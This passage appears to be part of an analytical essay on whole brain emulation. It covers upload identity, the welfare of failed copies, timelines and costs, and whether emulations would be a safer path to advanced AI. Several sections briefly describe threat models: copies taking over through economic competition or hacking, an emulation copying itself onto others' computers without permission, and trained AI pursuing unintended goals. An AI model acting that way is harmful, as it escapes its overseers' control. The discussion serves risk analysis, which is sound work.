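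Whether an emulation would be the same person as the original depends on the theory of identity. Biological theories require the same brain or organism to survive, which rules out uploading. Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity in memory, character and intentions, which an emulation might provide. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34 percent favoured a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent called this survival and 31 percent called it death. The 2020 edition of the survey asked about uploading itself, and just over half chose death while just over a quarter chose survival.

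#### A copy beside the original

Because the scan destroys the brain, the disagreement is about whether the person scanned survives. Chalmers illustrates the pessimistic view by imagining a scan that leaves the original unharmed. Dave walks out of the clinic, and a digital copy, DigiDave, wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that the man who walked out is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave here, it is hard to see how killing the original man could make DigiDave Dave.

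One view is that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. If Dave's brain is emulated, the biological Dave is the closest continuer while he lives, and the emulation, DigiDave, becomes the closest if he dies. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happened to someone else's body, which many philosophers find unacceptable.

#### Gradual and sudden replacement

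The optimistic argument uses gradual replacement again. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. It is hard to believe that any one month's operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. If he can survive the process over 100 months, perhaps he can survive it over an afternoon or a few seconds. An instant scan and copy looks like the limit of the same process.

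Critics can reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave is lost gradually. They can also say that the intermediate stages matter because the person continues through the old and new parts working together. This second reply is particularly damaging for emulation as researchers now plan it, because the original brain would be dead, perhaps for years, before anyone started the copy, so the old and new parts would never work together. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive even destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it. He is fairly confident only about gradual uploading, which nobody knows how to do.

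#### Two copies at once

Builders could also start two emulations from one scan, with no surviving original. Both would remember Dave's childhood and claim to be him. They cannot both be identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, yet within minutes they would be having different thoughts. There is also no reason to say that one of them is Dave rather than the other.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1984, in which surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into separate bodies. Chalmers reports that Parfit concluded the original person is not identical to either of the resulting people but has a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival. The relation is mainly psychological continuity, which, unlike identity, can link one person to two later ones. On this view, someone about to undergo a destructive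 scan could ask how much of their memory, character and plans would carry on, instead of whether the emulation would be them.

Parfit's view removes much of the puzzle but leaves practical problems. For example, two emulations of Dave can't both own his whole house. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, raises a deeper problem, arguing that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy. A person could then have as many instances as a novel has copies, which conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity.

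Modellers could also build an emulation by pooling data from many brains. It might be conscious, but the question of whether it is the same person as the original would not arise, because there would be no single original.

### Failed copies, deletion and consent

If emulations can be conscious, people could harm them long before any of them worked properly. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with a story set in 2080, in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her settings start as averages across many brains, so her thinking is incoherent. Engineers adjust the settings by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. She needs another million or so before she can think clearly. During this process,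 the engineers delete large numbers of earlier versions.

The story is deliberately extreme, and Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad do not present it as a forecast. But the problem of early versions is realistic, because nobody expects the first human emulation to work perfectly. A damaged emulation might be in pain or terror without being able to report it. Its builders could watch for the patterns of activity that accompany pain in people, but a malfunctioning model may enter states that no human brain has ever been in. They could disable the parts that produce pain, but this might damage other abilities. Being unable to form memories would not protect the emulation either. The frozen copy described earlier could still suffer for an hour, even if it then forgot.

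How bad it is to delete a copy depends partly on the dispute about identity. Suppose an emulation makes a duplicate of itself to work on a problem for an hour, and the operators then delete the duplicate. On Parfit's view, this may be little worse than forgetting an hour, since nearly everything that mattered in the duplicate continues in the original. If the duplicate was a separate person from the moment it started, the operators have killed someone. Deleting the last copy is harder to excuse on either view. Pausing an emulation and storing its state at least means it could be restarted.

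Consent is similarly complicated. Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent. Her later consent would mean little if her makers had shaped her wishes to obtain it. An emulation of a particular person would remember signing the consent form. If it is that person, the earlier consent has some weight, but the emulation should be able to change its mind, as patients can. If it is someone new, it has not consented.

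The volunteer's consent is also a problem, because no one can say whether the procedure would preserve their life or end it. Jeffrey Brown, who works on mapping the brain, warns in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that people could sacrifice their health or agency to build a digital model that is not really them.

These worries would not apply to the copies if Searle, Tononi or Seth is right that ordinary computers cannot be conscious. But builders would have to act before anyone had settled the question. Bradley and Saad suggest that it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has interests of her own at 50 percent or more. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1 percent. Both figures are judgements, but even the 1 percent figure has large consequences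 because one stage of Emma's testing lasts about 10 million subjective years. A 1 percent chance that those years count as much as human ones is equivalent, in expectation, to 100,000 years of human experience, or more than a thousand lifetimes.

### What each purpose requires

For emulation to serve as a route to advanced AI, the copy only has to behave intelligently. It could design a drug or prove a theorem whether or not it felt anything or was the same person who was scanned.

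Trusting a copy because people trusted the original requires more. The copy must share that person's dispositions, including how they act when tired, tempted or unobserved, and must keep them as it learns. This still does not require consciousness or personal identity, since a separate person with the same character would do. (Whether sharing a human's dispositions would make an emulation safe is a further question.)

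If an emulation is conscious and can suffer, it has interests that affect how its builders may treat it. Whether it is the same person as the volunteer who was scanned affects what the builders can honestly promise that volunteer. A company could build a highly intelligent and reliable emulation and still not know whether the volunteer had survived the scan.

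## The argument that emulations would be a safer kind of advanced AI

An emulation would inherit its values from the person it copied, along with their memories and sense of humour, so its makers would not have to specify those values themselves. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough to build them into a machine, and a trained AI can end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can, or AGI).

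In this plan, emulated researchers would then design other AI more safely than people could in a hurry. Suppose one side in an arms race has a four-year lead, as Salamon says the United States had with the nuclear bomb, and its emulations think a thousand times faster than people. The emulations would have 4,000 years of working time before anyone caught up.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad", revived the idea in 2023 with a plan to produce human emulations before 2040. He presented it in Oxford that May, at the meeting that Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes. He later discussed it online with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Their host said the plan was appealing because one could simply run AI safety researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

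The argument has five premises:

1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's values.
2. Those values are good enough to trust with a great deal of power.
3. They survive high speed, copying, isolation and self-modification.
4. Emulations arrive in time to affect how other advanced AI turns out.
5. They are cheap enough for people to use.

The argument depends on all five premises, so it can fail even if each is fairly likely. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 percent.

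### Whether a copy would keep the original's values

Training an AI on a person's words, or on recordings of their brain activity, would be easier than copying the brain, but Dalrymple would trust the result less. A trained system learns a pattern that fits its data, and in an unfamiliar situation it may extend that pattern in a way nobody wanted. If modellers had instead measured everything relevant about a brain's physical structure, they could calculate what its neurons would do next. Thiergart similarly worries that a network that learns to predict brain activity could match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside.

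This is a good argument for an emulation whose builders measured everything. It is weaker if they filled gaps in the measurements by fitting, which means using a computer to find parameters that make the model behave well, because they would again be relying on a learned pattern. With present methods, the gaps would be large. The fly vision networks described earlier performed almost equally well despite working differently inside. Fitted human emulations could likewise pass the same tests but differ in how much they care about other people.

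Sandberg asks whether an emulation would be human-like or merely "humanish", resembling people in behaviour but working differently. He thinks experimenters could test this by checking whether its responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. He also sees an advantage in people being able to recognise when a human mind goes wrong, which helps if the errors are obvious. An online memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, suggests that uploading could easily produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", which the operators would notice. They might not notice if slightly wrong plasticity rules gradually changed what the emulation cares about.

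There may also be no original person to compare the emulation with. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so there would be no single person whose character could be checked.

### Whether human values are good enough

A perfect emulation is only as trustworthy as the person it was copied from. Salamon told her audience that emulations would have human values, but added that this had downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

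The volunteers might not be typical people either, because the scan would kill them. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan expects them to be "deeply atypical" and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also accept serious risks for a goal, and that someone with a few weeks to live would have little to lose. These replies suggest that people would volunteer, but the project would need the much smaller group of volunteers who were also excellent researchers and unusually trustworthy.

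Even a well-chosen volunteer would have a track record only in ordinary human life, with colleagues, laws and limited power. The 2026 memo questions whether a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such different circumstances. It also argues that developers can see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put much more work into designing and testing the model. The greater visibility is less of an advantage over an emulation than over a living person, since operators could read every number in an emulation's memory. They would still have to work out what the numbers meant, which is also hard to do for the numbers inside a language model.

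Salamon's answer is to test the copies. Operators could put an emulation in a tempting situation and watch what it did. They could then restore it to its saved state, with no memory of the trial, and try a different situation. This would provide much better evidence than employers can get from references or interviews. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might rule out such tests. If emulations are conscious, the tests would mean repeatedly deceiving someone and erasing their memories of it.

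### What speed, copying and self-modification might change

#### Speed and isolation

An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience an hour's wait for a human's reply as six weeks. It could have a normal conversation only with other emulations, and nobody knows how a human mind would cope with living this way for centuries.

The hardware limits described earlier make this less of a worry, because they cap emulations at about five times human speed. An hour's wait would then feel like five hours. But the same limits remove most of the benefit that Salamon hoped for, because a four-year lead would give the emulations 20 years of working time instead of 4,000.

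#### Copying

Copies of one person would start with the same goals, so a team of them might cooperate unusually well. Operators could also save an emulation when it was rested and productive, and restart it from that point whenever its work declined. Salamon points out that a government could use the same method to keep its workers loyal, and that a group of copies could take over through economic competition or hacking. Copies would also share their original's blind spots, so having one check another's work would be a poor substitute for independent review.

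Copying could change which values are common among emulations, even if every copy were accurate and no emulation changed its own values. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations, or "ems". Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* explains that if ems are fast and easy to copy, a single scanned brain could become a vast population that humans could not keep up with. Hanson expects copying to continue until an extra copy earns only what it costs to run. Hardware owners would then have a strong incentive to copy whoever worked hardest for the least pay. After enough rounds of copying, most emulations might come from people who cared about little except work.

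The danger of emulation depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal. An emulation that could break into other people's computers could copy itself onto them without permission.

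Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, because slower chips would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations from the start.

#### Self-modification

Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part affects many others. Operators could still try variations at random, keep any that worked and copy them immediately. But she warns that edited brains could quickly stop being human in any useful sense. Small changes in brain chemistry alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. The memo argues that the effects of such a change would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI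 whose structure the developers control.

Leaving the emulations unmodified might not work either. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan predicts that ordinary human researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a plausible-sounding solution to AI safety and get everyone killed. Another thinks a hundred years would probably be enough if the problem has a solution at all. If the first commenter is right, emulations would have to become smarter than people to be useful, and the changes needed to make them smarter would put their values at the greatest risk.

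### A second transition

Salamon says emulation is "not a stable state" because, if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster. The age of emulations would end either with other kinds of AI or with a lasting halt to AI research. Nick Bostrom raises the same worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If emulations come first, the world has to survive two transitions, first to emulations and then to the AI that follows them.

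Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to advanced AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that developing emulations first carries a 5 percent risk before advanced AI arrives. Emulations then lower the total risk only if they reduce the risk from later AI to below about 16 percent. At that level, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80 percent, the same as on the direct route. If emulations reduce the later risk to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 14.5 percent. If their speed intensifies the race and the later risk stays at 20 percent, the total rises to 24 percent.

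Salamon thinks building emulations first would probably improve the odds of a safe outcome, though she presents this as a question worth investigating. People could prepare laws and safeguards for emulations in advance because they already know what human minds are like. Emulations might also take a longer view, since they need not die of old age. And emulations running at high speed could supervise AI experiments more easily, because the experiments would seem slower to them.

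Her strongest reason is the lead time, which depends on one project being well ahead of its rivals and willing to use that lead for safety. If several projects get emulations at about the same time, they all speed up and none of them gains any time. The comparison also assumes that emulations come before AGI, which now looks very unlikely.

### Whether emulations would arrive in time

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation would be possible before the middle of the century if technology kept improving at the same rate and the work received enough money. A more precise date that appears often in later writing, 2064, comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), though some papers credit it to the roadmap.

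#### Where the 2064 date comes from

Sandberg's model assumes that emulation needs three things: affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation arrives when the last of them does:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He did not know any of these values, so he had a computer draw them at random 100,000 times from ranges he thought reasonable. For example, he centred the range for the level of detail on detailed electrophysiology, set the computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, and assumed serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, half had it by 2064, and the middle half of the arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent fell before 2040.

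The result is sensitive to how computing costs fall. An earlier version with older data gave a median of 2059. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected that this version made costs level off permanently by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a plain exponential curve instead, it followed the slower long-run trend, and the median moved later, to 2115. He describes the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses, so 2064 is best read as one informed person's opinion from 2014.

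The model is more useful for thinking about warning time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's point that the order in which the technologies mature affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can see human emulation coming. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, with powerful computers already available. Hardware came last in 56 percent of Sandberg's runs and neuroscience in 35 percent. The situation in 2026 looks more like the neuroscience case, since an existing supercomputer could store a human brain's state at a moderate level of detail, but nobody can faithfully emulate even a worm.

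#### More recent estimates

Schons puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and the first human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both dates depend on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. He calls the dates optimistic and says the human one could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. Saad (2025) also says that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades.

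Dalrymple's date of 2040 assumed unlimited funding. His rough calculation starts with a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded 11-fold in each direction to about 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed he assumed, imaging it in ten years would take 600,000 light-sheet microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. An X-ray method might image it for about $3 billion, but only if a synapse's receptors can be identified from its shape. He thought there was roughly a 70 percent chance that identifying the proteins in neurons' membranes would be a major obstacle.

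An early emulation might also be of limited use. Dalrymple says that any uploading process he knows of would probably produce a mind that could not learn or form memories. In the discussion of his plan, one participant imagined scanning a mathematics olympiad champion just before the exam and guessed that the frozen copy would still do well. Another replied that the champion had done the important learning in the months before the exam. On this view, a frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of physics but could not build on its new ideas for long enough to write a groundbreaking paper.

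Frozen emulations might still help if people can divide hard problems into pieces so small that no emulation needs to remember the rest. Dalrymple is unsure whether they can. He also doubts that uploading would save the world even if the emulations could learn, which is part of why he has stopped pursuing it.

#### After human-level AI

Very capable AI could speed up emulation research, but some of the work would still take time in a laboratory. The memo estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and soon removed every obstacle except the physical ones:

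| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, and together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic estimate is about six months, which requires about $10 billion of equipment and everything working the first time. Its realistic estimate is more than a year. A careful team might also want to test the procedure on monkeys first, because it kills the person.

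Even a year's delay is a serious problem for an emulation meant to guide the development of AGI. The estimate also assumes help from the kind of AI that emulations were supposed to make safe. People would have little reason to trust the resulting emulations unless they could trust that AI to design the scan and fill in the missing biology, and if they could, they might not need emulations to supervise it.

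#### How trained AI compares

Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing trends centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but the answers date from 2023, and the median was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

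Trained AI can also already do far more than emulations can. By December 2026 it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The most advanced whole-animal model the memo could cite was BAAIWorm, a worm model that cannot learn.

The pace of AI development has changed some researchers' views on emulation. Schons began studying it mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, hoping that systems built from human brains would share human values. He is now less certain of this and gives more weight to emulation's uses in medicine and neuroscience. Speeding up emulation research might not help it catch up with other AI, because some of its results could speed up other AI too.

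### What an hour of emulated work would cost

The memo takes 20,000 H100-class chips as its central estimate for one emulation. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

An emulation working at human speed would cost about $40,000 an hour, 200 times the $200 or so that a skilled person costs. If it ran at five times human speed for the same hourly cost, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the human price. The hourly cost ranges from $20,000 to $80,000, depending on the number of chips.

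Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. A research institute of 100 emulations would cost $35 billion a year and use two million chips, about 5 percent of the 40 million that the memo expects to exist by the end of 2026. All 40 million chips could run about 2,000 emulations, which is fewer than the number of staff at a large university.

Emulations compare even less favourably with trained AI. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. Such a model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, whereas an emulation would need several hours, so its document would cost roughly a million times as much. Emulations could still be used for a few decisions that require a particular human's judgement, but for most of these the living human is available at $200 an hour.

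These figures use 2026 prices, so they are reasonable for emulations that arrive soon after AGI but unreliable for the late 2040s. If the hardware cost of an emulation, including memory, halved every two years, it would match the human wage after about 15 years at human speed, or 11 years at five times human speed. Hanson's economy of copies would then become possible, unless trained AI had already taken the work.

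High prices would also prevent the sudden flood of emulations that Eckersley and Sandberg worried about. At $40,000 an hour, there would be only a few dozen emulations, and governments would have time to write laws for them.

#### Making emulations cheaper

Operators could use an emulation to train a smaller neural network that behaves the same way, a process called distillation. This may greatly reduce the computation needed. The memo cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that matching the brain's useful work takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, well under a thousandth of what the most computationally demanding brain model requires.

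But a distilled copy would only be a trained simulation of the emulation, so Dalrymple's reason for trusting emulations would no longer apply. The copy might imitate the next few seconds of behaviour well and still drift away from the original over months. Training it on longer behaviour could mean running the original emulation through years of experience to collect data.

Researchers could instead study a single emulation to learn how human values work, then apply the findings to other AI. This would take fewer resources than running a large team of emulations. However, one person's values may not represent everyone's, and researchers can already interview living people, run experiments with them, and study language models that have learned a great deal about human values from text.

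### If the world halted other AI development

Emulation is most likely to matter if governments become alarmed enough about AI to impose a lasting, worldwide halt on its development. Emulations would then no longer have to compete with steadily improving trained AI, and their builders would have time to test plasticity in animals, repeat failed experiments and choose volunteers carefully.

How long the halt must last depends on when it begins. If it begins after AGI exists, and the rules allow researchers to use that AI for biology, a year or two might be enough. If it begins earlier, Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is a better guide, and the halt would have to last for decades. It would also need an exception for emulation, since a machine with 20,000 AI chips is what inspectors would be looking for.

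The memo uses this scenario to estimate the value of spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrives. It assumes that the money would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because later AI would redo most of the work. That helps only if the halt collapses during the time saved. If the halt has a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, emulations take T months to build, and the spending saves Δ months, the chance that it makes the difference is approximately:

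hΔ e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is at most 0.9 percent, when the halt lasts 12 months on average. It is lower for a very stable halt, which would survive until the emulations were ready anyway, and for a very fragile one, which would collapse long before then.

The memo uses 0.3 percent as the more realistic figure. It then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10 percent chance that world politics permits a halt if they are useful, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Multiplying the four figures gives a three-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe for the $100 million.

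The estimate depends heavily on guesses. A 50 percent chance of a halt, for example, would make it five times as large. It also measures the value of spending money now, which is low mainly because the money saves little time. Emulations themselves could be worth much more if a halt gave researchers long enough to build them.

Even then, emulations would have to offer something that living researchers could not, because people could spend the same years working on AI safety for much less money. Running at five times human speed would help, as would keeping the same trusted experts at work for longer than a human career. More ambitiously, researchers could start with a faithful copy and make it more intelligent in small steps, going back to an earlier version whenever tests suggested its values had changed. A long halt would give them time to do this, since no rival could overtake the project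 by skipping the tests. They would still have to judge whether a mind becoming more intelligent than their own had changed its values or only come to understand them better.

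## The argument that emulation research speeds up other AI

Emulation research could affect AI long before anyone emulates a whole brain, and even if nobody ever does. Along the way, researchers would learn to build partial emulations, working models of some parts or functions of a brain. For example, a program that accurately predicted one human neuron's behavior over weeks, including changes in its synapses, would count as a partial emulation even if it couldn't think or speak.

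Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a finished human emulation but oppose the research that leads to it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can emulate a whole brain without first being able to emulate parts of it.
2. Some of those parts will be useful long before the whole works.
3. AI developers will take the useful parts and build on them.
4. The parts carry ability without human values.

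If all four are true, research meant to produce a trustworthy human mind will probably help companies build untrustworthy AI first.

### Why the parts would come first

Neuroscience has so far advanced through intermediate stages. One can imagine a project that skipped them, in which engineers spent 95 percent of their time on a scanner that produced no data, then switched it on and obtained a complete brain. But some cells are rare or hard to reach, and some processes take milliseconds while others take weeks, so researchers will probably solve the easier problems first. The harder ones could hold up a complete emulation for decades.

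Critics of emulation research doubt that a single well-funded project could keep its partial results secret until it finished, because it would need many people for many years, and some would leave for other jobs. Outsiders would learn what to try even from a rumour that a method worked.

Another way to avoid speeding up other AI would be to copy the brain without learning how it works, which was the hope in the 2008 roadmap. But a team that could copy a whole cortex could also copy a small piece of it, and so could anyone who obtained the team's tools. The plan may also be impractical. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can upload a brain without first understanding its design. He points out elsewhere that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 arcade game *Pong* in real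 time by simulating individual transistors. Emulating the game is practical only because programmers understand its logic.

Starting with animals would make the work easier to check. One supporter of emulation argues that ordinary people could compare a mouse with its copy, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. Critics worry that an AI company could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it for the company's own purposes. The result might be very capable but would have no human conscience built in.

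This is why the fourth premise is plausible. The rules that govern how synapses change presumably work in much the same way in kind people and cruel ones. Human decency probably depends on many other features of the brain, and a partial emulation could leave out most of them and still be useful to an AI company.

### Why the research might do harm until it almost succeeds

On this view, the benefit comes almost entirely at the end, while the harm builds up along the way. Critics put the harmful stretch at roughly 5 to 95 percent of the way to a full emulation. A simple calculation shows what follows. Let B be the benefit of a finished emulation, p the chance that the project finishes, and H the harm done by the parts that other developers pick up. They can pick up the parts whether or not the project finishes, so its expected value is:

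pB − H

The project is worthwhile only if p, its chance of finishing, is greater than H/B, the ratio of harm to benefit. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the project needs a better than 10 percent chance of finishing. A grant that takes the field from 20 to 30 percent of the way to a finished emulation, without making it any more likely that the field will finish one, adds harm but no benefit.

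Some incomplete copies might also be useful for safety, which would soften this conclusion. A frozen emulation would not reveal the brain's learning rules, but critics expect it to be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist. A copy that learned and stayed faithful for a limited time would be more valuable. One participant in the debate estimates a better than 20 percent chance that a well-organised group of copies, each faithful for six months, could protect the world from dangerous AI. An opponent of the research found that estimate reasonable, but guessed that such a copy would be about as hard to build as one that stayed faithful indefinitely.

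The argument is weak if H is close to zero, because even a small chance of finishing would then justify the work.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

Zanichelli and colleagues hope to infer how human neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned in small animals. They cite a 2021 study of mouse cortex that provides some evidence this can work, since it found that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But an emulation needs other values besides strength, and nobody has a comparable way to predict how a synapse will change over the following week.

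Suppose a team has an accurate wiring diagram of a mathematician's brain but does not know how her synapses change overnight. As a shortcut, it could use machine learning to try millions of rules and keep whichever one made the copy best at learning mathematics. The copy would improve, but many different rules might produce the same improvement, and the test would not favor the human one. The copy might behave like the mathematician for half a minute, then gradually turn into a different kind of mind as its artificial learning accumulated.

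The fly vision networks described earlier had the same problem on a small scale, since they performed almost equally well but worked differently inside. Critics therefore argue that each gap filled by training for performance makes the copy more capable without making it more human. The team would also have shown AI companies how to take whatever brain data are available and train the rest. Some proposals go further and start with a trained network for each brain region, then replace each network with a biological model when one becomes available. Early versions of such a system would be ordinary trained AI, shaped by brain data.

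The objection is weaker when the team trains on measurements of real neurons, because those measurements can rule out a model that performs well but works differently from the brain. A higher score on a task might not. Training a copy to imitate the mathematician's behaviour falls in between. It would push the copy towards her habits, but language models imitate people quite well without working as human brains do.

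### Whether mapping connections is safer

Byrnes weakly agrees that a group trying to build human emulations would probably do more harm than good. But he has argued since 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would help with alignment (making AI reliably do what people want) more than it would help build more powerful AI.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the brain contains two very different kinds of machinery. He attributes human intelligence mainly to one of them, a large learning algorithm centred on the cortex that works in roughly the same way throughout. Biologists can study such an algorithm in small samples, and they have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Byrnes thinks a map of the whole brain would add little. It would also show the cortex at only one moment, so it might reveal what an animal knows but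 not how it works out something new.

Human drives, such as the wish for company, come from what he calls the "Steering Subsystem". He describes it as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers carefully work out the function of about ten groups a year, and at that pace 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A whole-brain map could show them which groups matter most, so they could study those first. If particular circuits make people capable of kindness, engineers might be able to give an AI something similar.

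Byrnes adds that AI developers can build powerful systems without understanding human drives, so they have little reason to study those drives themselves. But someone trying to build more powerful AI is likely to do research on the cortex anyway.

Byrnes's opponents object that an organisation that wanted to emulate a whole brain would have to map the cortex as well, and then work out how it learns. They also distrust this kind of argument, because AI safety researchers have often accepted a small speed-up in AI in exchange for progress on safety, and they think the results have been bad. Byrnes replies that this record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all in advance.

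Part of the disagreement is about strategy. Someone who mainly wants to delay advanced AI will oppose anything that might bring it closer. Byrnes thinks an indefinite delay is very unlikely, so he would accept a small speed-up in return for a better chance of making AI safe. His argument is fairly strong for a project that publishes wiring maps and studies the circuits behind human drives, but it gives little support to a full emulation programme, which would also need the cortex's plasticity rules.

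Even the maps may not be ready before superhuman AI arrives. Byrnes has suggested that a basic human connectome might be available in 2040, or in 2050 or later with less funding, and researchers would then need years to interpret it. He still thinks it would be worth having, because he is less sure than most of his colleagues that superhuman AI will arrive within 20 years.

### How much sooner AI might arrive

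*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to estimate the size of the harm. It asks how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research, and arrives at about a day. (The appendix containing the estimate is mostly the work of the AI model Claude.)

The calculation needs two numbers. One is F, the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. The other is S, the amount the world spends each year on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI. If advanced AI is T years away, neuroscience will contribute F × T years of progress in that time, and the $100 million will account for a fraction 100 million/(S × T) of the spending. T cancels out:

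time saved = F × (100 million / S)

The memo's central figures are 3 percent for F and about $1.4 billion for S, which give 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days. Its low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The figure for F comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network used to process images. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have none. The memo's most likely value for F is zero, but its average is 3 percent to allow for surprises. The high estimate of 10 percent corresponds to a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that brings AI forward by five years.

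Critics of emulation research can accept this history and still reject the forecast. They argue that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because it has not yet had much to offer, and that a working emulation of a piece of human cortex would be a different kind of resource from anything before it. The estimate also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. If it helped ten times as much, the central figure would be about eight days.

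The memo estimates that the same $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only three in a million, so speeding up advanced AI by even a day could cancel the benefit. If getting advanced AI a full year sooner would raise the risk by 0.14 percentage points, getting it 0.8 days sooner would raise it by about three in a million. If losing a year of preparation would raise the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points, the memo's own figures imply that the grant does slightly more harm than good.

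The memo's method is reasonable for a small, early-stage project, since $100 million would not bring anyone close to emulating a human cortex. It is much less informative about a multibillion-dollar programme nearing success, because that is when the parts would be most valuable to other developers.

### Flourish

The argument assumes that AI developers will use what they can learn from brains, and the startup Flourish is already an example. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing *Wired*, says the company raised $500 million in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth coming from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Flourish's founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist whose previous company developed a wristband that reads hand gestures.

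Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes the startup as reverse-engineering real neurons to make AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop. A French report, *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, says the goal is to discover the "fundamental algorithm of thought" through biological experiments. Flourish is not trying to emulate anyone's brain. It plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers think are key to processing information. It expects a breakthrough within five years.

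In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company is in talks with a chipmaker. SiliconANGLE describes no laboratory results and does not say whether the first product will use anything Flourish learns from brain tissue, or whether the company will publish its findings.

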